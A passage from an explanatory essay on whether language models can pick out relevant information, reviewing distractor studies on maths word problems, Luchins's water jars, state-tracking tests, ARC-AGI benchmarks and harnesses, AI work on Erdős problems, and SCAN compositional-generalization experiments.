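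When Shi and colleagues told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, its accuracy rose from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. When they generated 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one, it rose to 88.1 per cent. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7 per cent of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence had usually made the right answer less likely but not impossible.

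Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the irrelevant facts harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then added "No-Op" clauses, which seem relevant to the question but require no operation. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted five and answered 185.

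The table gives the percentage of correct answers from five of the models on three versions of the questions.

| Model | New names and numbers only | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

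The weaker models did much worse on longer questions, whatever the extra clauses contained. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with two more relevant clauses as without them, while its score fell 15 points when a single irrelevant clause was added. Length therefore doesn't explain this drop, and o1-preview was noticeably worse at ignoring extra information than at using it.

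Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number would have worked well in training, much as grass is a good sign of a cow in most photographs. They noticed that models tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount. This works when the discount is relevant, as in some of the questions with relevant clauses, where a phone bill has a 25 per cent discount, but fails when it is irrelevant.

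The policy can be reasonable outside school too, since people seldom mention that five kiwis were small unless it bears on their question. This excuse is weak for some No-Op items. One asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies at given prices, and adds that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10 per cent off the current prices. But another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the food to be donated. The word "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer, and some people would probably make the same subtraction. The study reports no human scores, so it can't show how much worse the models were than people.

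### Which details distract a model

Codex solved 80.7 per cent of the problems when the added irrelevant sentence was about a different topic, such as somebody's shoe size, but only 63.1 per cent when it was about the problem's own topic. Codex also did worse when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem than when it mentioned a stranger. Whether the added number was close in size to the others mattered less.

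*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests whether the mere presence of an extra number could explain the errors by comparing No-Op clauses with filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. Filler that contained the same number as the No-Op clause lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the models wrote out their steps, and by about 7 when they answered directly. The No-Op clauses lowered accuracy by roughly twice as much as this filler when the models wrote out their steps, and by roughly one and a half times as much when they answered directly. So an extra number does some harm even in a sentence with no apparent connection to the question, and it does more when the sentence makes it look useful.

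These results count against the idea that language models have no sense of what is relevant. If they had none, shoe sizes should distract them as much as the age of Claire's father does. The models seem to rely on signs such as a shared topic, a familiar person or a quantity, which usually do indicate that a fact matters. They go wrong when a sentence has all these signs but makes no difference to the answer. We would expect this from a system that has learned what tends to be relevant in a certain kind of text but doesn't always check whether a particular fact is needed.

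A model without any of this sensitivity would avoid distractions but also miss useful hints. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of" to complete. Its top choices included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The fact about Russia could be called irrelevant because it does not contain the answer, but it indicates what sort of answer the writer has in mind. Text on an unrelated topic slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models tested.

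### Results from 2025 and 2026

Codex and o1-preview are old models, so their scores are no guide to what current ones can do. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tests later models on school problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8. The two best performers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did significantly worse as researchers added more irrelevant facts. DeepSeek V3's performance dropped more than Gemini's once there were more than two such facts.

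*DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. When the problems contained distractors, the ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. The largest loss was on one set of problems, where the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, fell from 53.7 to 13 per cent. Reasoning models lost less, between 14.2 and 19.9 points, but generated about five times as much text. The most harmful distractors gave quantities belonging to someone or something connected with the subject of the question, which agrees with Codex's results in English.

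Writing out more steps therefore reduced the distraction but did not remove it. However, even the most accurate model in that comparison, Qwen 3 8B, was fairly small, and models have generally had much less Bangla than English to learn from. Both tests are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates may not hold for those models.

Skill at mathematics is also not a safe sign that models have stopped making these mistakes. Millière and Buckner note that leading models can increasingly solve advanced competition problems that require step-by-step proofs. These problems are very hard, but they usually contain little information beyond what the solver needs. A model could therefore improve at them for years without any practice at ignoring irrelevant details.

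### Changing a problem that the model knows

A model can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a detail that matters. The old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers must appear very often in the data that language models learn from. If someone instead asks whether one kilogram of metal is heavier than two kilograms of feathers, a model that answers "They weigh the same" has treated the question as the familiar riddle and ignored the word "two".

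Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of this riddle. Researchers have found similar failures after making trivial changes to other familiar tasks. Critics infer that the models rely on patterns tied to particular content. But the studies behind this claim date from 2023 and 2024, and once a variation becomes well known, it can enter the training data of later models. A newer model's success on the feathers variation would then be evidence only that it had learned that version as well as the original, so researchers need new variations for each generation of models.

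Language models also have to distinguish changes that affect the method of solution from changes that do not. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced only the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, so the original method still worked. But 21 of the 25 models they tested did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones, perhaps because some of the originals had been in the models' training data. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, at 95 per cent on the originals and 94.9 on the altered versions. The evidence for a general drop also depends on the choice of statistical test. Ivanova and colleagues argued for a different test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under its assumptions.

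A model that still answers correctly when a problem's numbers change may have learned a general method instead of memorizing answers, but this doesn't show that it can tell when the method applies. Someone who has only learned to multiply speed by time will get the distance wrong if the question mentions that the car stopped for an hour of the trip. Tests can check for this kind of mistake by changing a condition of the problem, not just the numbers.

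Correcting one of these mistakes may make the other more likely. A model trained to discount surprising details would probably subtract the small kiwis less often, but it might also disregard the second kilogram of feathers. Shi and colleagues found no drop in performance on ordinary problems when they told models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. That is reassuring, but ordinary problems seldom contain a surprising detail that matters. A better test would pair two versions of each question, such as one in which Oliver's five small kiwis still count and one in which he throws them away. A model would get credit only if it answered both correctly, so it could not score well by using every detail or by ignoring every odd one.

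### Luchins's water jars

People also stick to a familiar method when a problem has changed. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this with puzzles about measuring water in three jars, A, B and C. In one of them, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice:

127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

After practising on puzzles with the solution B − A − 2C, people kept using it when jars A, B and C held 23, 49 and 3 units and the target was 20. This works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but filling A and pouring off enough to fill C is much shorter and also leaves 23 − 3 = 20. People who had just learned the long method overlooked the shorter one, which is easy to see for anyone who comes to the jars fresh.

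This resembles what critics say about neural networks. Experience taught people which features of a puzzle to attend to, and they fitted a new puzzle to the pattern without checking whether that pattern was still the best one. But they still got the right amount of water and only took longer than necessary, whereas a model that answers the feathers riddle from memory gives a false answer. A closer parallel would be a puzzle on which the practised formula fails. With jars of 30, 60 and 4 and a target of 26, for example, B − A − 2C gives 22, while A − C gives 26. Even then, someone who tried the formula would discover the error by doing the subtraction. The feathers riddle has no such check, because "They weigh the same" sounds equally plausible whether or not it is true.

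Mirzadeh and colleagues gave language models something like Luchins's practice session. Before a question with an irrelevant clause, they showed the models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the clause. A model could have answered correctly by repeating the practised steps with the new numbers. Yet some models hardly improved, while others that were much worse at ordinary questions improved a great deal.

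Mirzadeh and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign of a deeper weakness in reasoning. They may be right, but the result does not fit the simplest version of the critics' case, because blindly repeating the examples in the prompt would have helped. Such repetition plausibly explains why some weak models did so well. The models that failed may have considered the new clause and misjudged it. So a model can score low on this test because it follows the examples too little, even if its tendency to subtract came from earlier training. Researchers would have to examine the wrong answers, and preferably the models' internal workings, to tell what caused the errors.

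### What shared mistakes prove

Language models and people also share content effects, meaning that the subject of a logical problem affects how well they solve it. The argument about roses and flowers is one example. Another comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. A person must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule.

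People find the abstract version of the Wason selection task hard. They do better when the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be old enough. The logic is the same, but it is fairly obvious that one should check the person with the beer and the person who is under age. According to Millière and Buckner, Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, were more accurate when a problem's content agreed with its logic, on this task and others. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

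Shi and colleagues mention psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. If one failure of this kind showed that a system could not reason or judge what matters, it would show the same about these people. So a critic can't conclude that the model has no ability to judge relevance just because it subtracted the small kiwis.

The failures could still be harmful, and their causes could differ from those of human mistakes. A model might make human mistakes because it processes content somewhat as people do, or because it learned from text containing those mistakes. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model only picked up the mistakes from text, it should make fewer of them on topics nobody has written about.

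The rate of failure also matters, but there is little evidence on how often people fail. GPT-4o was wrong on more than a third of the No-Op questions. If schoolchildren under the same conditions were also wrong on a third, the questions would be at least part of the cause, but if they were wrong on 5 per cent, the model would have a weakness that children of that age do not share. The effect of correction matters too. A child who learns that small kiwis should be counted will presumably not subtract small lemons the next day. The models did not always generalise in this way. Eight solved examples with irrelevant clauses of other kinds did not improve Llama 3 8B's results, and made those of a version of Phi-3 slightly worse.

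### Putting the frame problem to language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, the independent researcher Shoko Oka tested models on the frame problem itself, using a prompt in which the model is a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts, including an old café, children playing in a square, an apartment building that might collapse, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model must say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then revise the plan to account for a closed path and an added trip to a museum.

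Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models or model versions, and a separate ChatGPT-4o session marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41. The best of the small open models, Phi 3 and an instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B, scored about 28, and some others scored close to zero. Oka cautiously concludes that some models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

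Several features of the test call for more caution. The only grader was one of the tested models, and no people took the test for comparison. Oka describes the answers of Phi 3 and a compressed version of it as superficially identical in content, yet the grader gave one 28 points and the other 19. There was also no answer key. One of the ten facts is that windows in a distant building have suddenly started flashing, and the grader criticized ChatGPT-4o for treating this as relevant in some trials but not in others. Flashing windows could mean a party or a fire, so it is hard to say which was right. The prompt doesn't include a map, so nobody could work out whether the dangerous building is near the route.

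The prompt also gives the model the ten facts to sort, whereas Dennett's robots had to find the relevant facts themselves. In a fairer version, a user would ask for directions to the library in the middle of a long conversation, an hour after someone had mentioned the dangerous building.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested whether models can track what changes and what stays the same in simple artificial worlds of blocks, crates and trucks. The model receives the starting position and a sequence of up to 19 actions, then must say, for example, whether a certain crate is clear. Unlike Oka's questions, these have definite answers, although one of the collections contained a number of wrong answers, and Wu and Liu corrected those they could identify.

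When they read through the mistakes of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, they recognized three problems from the days of logic-based AI:

- The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The models sometimes changed the state of objects that had nothing to do with the action, or failed to update those that did.
- The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. If someone lifts one block off another and puts it on the table, the lower block no longer has anything on top of it. Models sometimes updated the block that had moved and forgot the one underneath, which is close to the mistake that Dennett's R1 made with the wagon and the bomb.
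- The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action requires, which are hard to list completely. The prompts stated these conditions, but models sometimes failed to recognize that an action met them, or added conditions of their own and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding them.

The last kind of mistake bears most on the question of relevance, because the model put its own expectations ahead of the information in the prompt. The same thing goes wrong in the altered riddle. But Wu and Liu do not report how often each kind of mistake occurred, and the resemblance to the old problems may be superficial. McCarthy and Hayes could not find a compact way to write down what stays the same, whereas these models seem to have the general idea that moving one crate leaves the others where they are, but to lose track in particular cases. A person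 tracking 19 moves without pencil and paper would make many of the same errors.

Wu and Liu's remedy is to call the model separately for each action, give it the current state of the world, and have it write out the state of every object before going on to the next action. This often helped. On questions about the effects of actions in a world of crates, trucks and hoists, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79 to 91 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 58 to 44 per cent.

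The method writes out every fact instead of judging which ones matter, so it is practical only in a small world. In one of the artificial worlds, the starting description lists every connection between places. GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state of that world fell from 80 to 53 per cent when it used the method. The percentages suggest that this test had only about 15 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Wu and Liu attribute the fall to the long description, which they say made it hard for the models to extract the relevant information.

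## Tasks designed to be new to the machine

If networks only fit new cases to learned categories, they should fail at tasks unlike anything in their training data. Altered riddles and word problems are a weak test of this, because language models have learned from enormous numbers of riddles and word problems. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed the ARC puzzles as a stronger test. AI systems failed most of them for years, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. People disagree about whether the puzzles were still new to those models.

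### From coloured grids to games without instructions

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to another grid. Suppose the first grid of one pair has a blue square, a red bar and, on the right, a large green blob, and the second has only the blob. The rule might be to keep what is green, what is on the right or what is largest. If the largest shape in the next pair is also kept, but is red and on the left, the rule can't depend on colour or position. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists keeping the largest shape among its example rules, along with completing a pattern and moving objects as if gravity pulled them. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so the solver has to work out each time which features matter.

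The original puzzles of 2019 are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the corner. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

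The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly good human player needed *h* actions and the model took *a*, the score is

(h/a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent. A total score of 10 per cent therefore does not mean that the model won one game in ten.

The Foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it considered a game for inclusion if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

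### How quickly the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 97.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24 per cent, but it was a small model running under tight computing limits. The blogger Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90 per cent on both sets.

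Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another. These official scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish.

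Networks no longer fail at these tasks. Models may now be able to find what matters in a new task, or training on similar puzzles may have made the tasks familiar. The software around the models may also explain part of the improvement.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

The early failures were much as the critics would have predicted. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It used AI tools to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, then checked the findings by hand. The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout.

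Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions, on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

OpenAI blamed part of the trouble on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. This might explain why GPT-5.5 kept changing its interpretation of a game about mirrored movement, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. It doesn't explain as well why Opus 4.7 held on to one wrong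 theory.

### Two harnesses

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol in a new harness that kept the model's reasoning between actions and summarized old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus 5 earned that on the private games, which are harder, and in the official harness. Chollet replied that a company may not use a harness made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if it reports them.

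ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes each model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing memory. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning and compact long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning setting.

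| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also corrects a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

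But the title is overstated. According to ARC Prize, the adapter manages the model's memory and gives it no information about how any game works. Human players also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer.

The Standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what will be relevant later, because the model can keep only its notes and has to decide at every turn what to put in them. This is harder than judging what matters now. Some of the gap between the two columns may come from notes that left out things the model later needed. Compaction also leaves things out, but it doesn't require the model to choose after every action.

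A harness can contribute more to a model's score if its designers have studied the games. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games, and the Foundation then tried it on others. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent either way. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. However, TR87 is not among the three games that the Foundation says the harness was for, so the harness may have helped on some unseen games but not others.

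A model can also learn what matters from another model. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 per cent after learning from manuals GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi is a software developer describing his own product, but his account illustrates why a high score on the public games is poor evidence of discovery, since the second model could read in the manuals which features mattered.

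### Were the games still new?

The Foundation itself believes models had become familiar with the older puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation thinks something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

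Researchers at Cognizant trained a transformer with only 75 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Training on ARC puzzles alone was therefore enough for a good score on the first set, but we would not expect it to teach a model what is relevant in an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

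ARC-AGI-3 tries to prevent this by publishing only 25 of its 135 games and making the private ones deliberately different. Its designers also checked for games that were too alike. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These measures make it hard to practise the test games, but a company could still generate thousands of games of the same general kind.

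The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence that Opus 5 had practised in this way. Unlike earlier models, it was developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found that its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

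Nobody can discover a game's rules before interacting with it, so Opus 5 must have recognized a familiar kind of puzzle. It happened to be right, but it was still assimilating the game to a category it had learned. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this genre, though results on Witness can't establish what data Anthropic used. The lower score on the unfamiliar combination is also only one result. Running Astra on Witness would be a better test of whether its gains are general than another score on ARC-AGI-3.

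Some familiarity with games is fair, because the human testers had presumably played other games and knew that a first level usually teaches the controls. But the scores do not measure how far a player can go beyond the games it has practised, which is the question here.

### How the players found the answer

Counting actions helps to rule out blind search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview of the games scored 12.58 per cent with a network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It tried as many of these as it could, without identifying the goal, so that it might win by chance. Astra, by contrast, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, when run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter.

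This is impressive, but it does not distinguish discovery from familiarity, because a player who had practised similar games would also need fewer actions. The count also excludes anything a model works out between actions, so Astra could consider a hundred irrelevant possibilities, as Dennett's R2D1 did, and still make one good move. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they solved. The cost suggests a great deal of computation, although prices are only a rough measure of it.

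Astra's notes are better evidence that it picked out what mattered. In one game, it reduced a screen of 4,096 cells to a turn number, a position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. In others, it recorded the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. Earlier models also took notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise. The Standard harness carries these notes forward and discards the private reasoning, so Astra's later decisions depended on the notes, and a bad choice of what to record would have harmed its play.

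Researchers could learn more by comparing how people and models figure out an unfamiliar game than by comparing only their final scores. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they learn ARC-AGI-3 games, for comparison with public records of how models play them. For example, people might drop a wrong theory after one surprising move and a model only after fifty, even if their final scores are similar.

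ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to Jaeger and colleagues' claim that no algorithm can cope with undefined problems, because the instructions tell the model to win but not what counts as winning. But the designers had fixed a goal for it to find, and ARC Prize accepts that the games, unlike the real world, have closed-ended goals and fixed mechanics. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

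### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, though it may have learned methods that work on it. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many. Astra's success rate could therefore be high or very low.

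*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also reports failures. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers tested five AI systems, one of which, GPT-6 Astra, resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent).

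This is a low score on an exceptionally hard test. Bloom wanted problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced them. He also chose from the Erdős problems still open after AI systems had solved others, so the set probably leaves out many of the easiest ones for current models. The score does not show how often Astra would succeed on an ordinary unsolved question.

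By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The solutions were not subject to the benchmark's limits on money and time, so the 17 should not be compared with Astra's two. Fair tests of models trained after the solutions appeared will have to leave out these 17.

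The solutions depend on known methods to varying degrees, and a known method can still be hard to find. Quanta describes one AI solution that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Because the branch already existed, the system arguably fitted a new case to an old category, as Huygens did with light. But it also made the kind of distant connection that impressed Fodor, and mathematicians had missed it.

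How the system made the choice matters, because with a checker that rejects every faulty proof, it can try many unpromising ideas and keep the one that works. A driver approaching an accident cannot do this. The $300 limit makes such a search harder but does not exclude it. In Epoch's tests, the system can also consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers, far more than it could read closely on that budget. Epoch publishes full records of some attempts, which researchers could use to count how many papers and approaches a system tried before it found the useful one.

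People also helped select the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi notes that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, later proved one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat. He suggests that the obstacle is often just that nobody has asked the right question. Those models could evidently find a proof once someone had pointed them to the problem, which is easier than working out which of thousands of open problems was ready to be solved.

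## Whether changes of architecture have helped

A new commercial model usually differs from the one before it in design, training data, size and the software around it. If it is better at picking out what matters, researchers cannot tell from its score which of these changes helped. Smaller experiments are more informative because researchers can change a network's design without changing its training, or the reverse.

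### New commands made of familiar words

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks could recombine words they had learned in training. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, in which each command translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" translates into two jumps, and "jump around right" into a right turn followed by a jump, done four times. The networks were recurrent, meaning they processed one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words.

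Trained on a random four-fifths of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network was right 99.8 per cent of the time. One network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of the new ones right. The networks did much worse when the new commands differed systematically from those used in training. After training on commands that took up to 22 actions, the best network correctly carried out only 20.8 per cent of those that took 24 or more. Its score rose to 60.2 per cent when the researchers gave it the number of actions to produce, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

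Another network succeeded only on some commands of eight or nine words. In training, the longest sequences of actions had always come from commands of that length, so the network may have learned the shortcut of associating long sequences with long commands. But "jump around left thrice" has only four words and requires 24 actions.

In the hardest test, the networks learned "jump" only by itself, but learned "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. They then failed badly at carrying out commands such as "jump twice". Marcus's networks, which had no odd numbers to copy in training, failed in a similar way. A rule that "jump" always stands alone fits the training examples as well as the intended rule does.

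Changes of design helped to varying degrees. On the random test, the best of the simplest recurrent networks scored less than 1.5 per cent without attention, while the average with attention was 59.7 per cent. But without attention these networks did equally badly on their training commands, so attention mainly helped them to learn the task at all. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes work by Dessì and Baroni in which convolutional networks recombined words better than recurrent ones. However, the convolutional networks' mistakes were not systematic. A network that has learned what "twice" means should not get it right with some verbs and wrong with others.

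*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a clearer success. Someone who knows only that "dax" is a verb can use it in "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what it means. The researchers built a network that handles a word's role in the sentence separately from its meaning, and it did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The improvement came from the design, but people had worked out beforehand that the separation mattered. Chollet warns that this kind of help can make a system look more general than it is.

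A network's failure on SCAN also doesn't prove that its design is at fault. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. It also cites Liska and colleagues, who trained identical recurrent networks on another task from different starting weights. A small number learned to combine operations properly, so the design allowed the right generalization, although training seldom led to it.

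### The same design with different training

Lake and Baroni later changed the training instead of the architecture in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They gave a standard transformer a new miniature language in every training episode, with some examples and a new instruction to carry out. If "dax" produces a red circle, "dax fep" produces three red circles and "wif" produces a green one, the transformer should answer "wif fep" with three green circles. Since the words changed their meanings between episodes, the transformer could not rely on remembered meanings and had to learn how to work them out from the examples in each episode. Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning for compositionality.

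Twenty-five people were given 14 examples from one such language and asked to carry out ten new instructions. People gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the transformer 82.4 per cent. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the transformer 77.8 per cent.

The researchers deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training, at about the rate people made them, so the closeness of these scores is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative result is that the most systematic version of the transformer got every answer right when it always gave its most probable answer.

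The transformer of 2023 differed from the recurrent networks of 2017 in both design and training, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of the two. But in the later study, Lake and Baroni also compared transformers trained in different ways. They measured how well each one predicted people's answers by the logarithm of the probability it gave them. Scores closer to zero are better. The transformer trained on changing languages scored −358, and one without this training scored −1,265. A third was also given a new language in each episode, but it only had to copy one of the examples, and it scored −1,586. Varying the language was therefore not enough unless the training also required the transformer to recombine what it had just learned.

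A program made of symbolic rules, with some human biases added, predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer, with a score of −357. But Lake and Baroni had given the program the correct grammar, which the transformer had to infer.

The same kind of training reduced errors to less than 1 per cent on SCAN tests like the one with "jump", which cover new words and new combinations of words but not new sentence structures. To train the transformer, the researchers repeatedly swapped the meanings of words of the same type. In effect, this taught the network that whatever holds for "walk" should hold for "jump", so people still supplied part of the judgment about what was relevant. Critics later found failures on trivial variations, which are consistent with this limit.

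*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* adds evidence that training was the cause. After practice on many tasks, a network could combine rules about colours and animals in ways that its examples had not shown. Like people, it learned these rules better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Adding a memory

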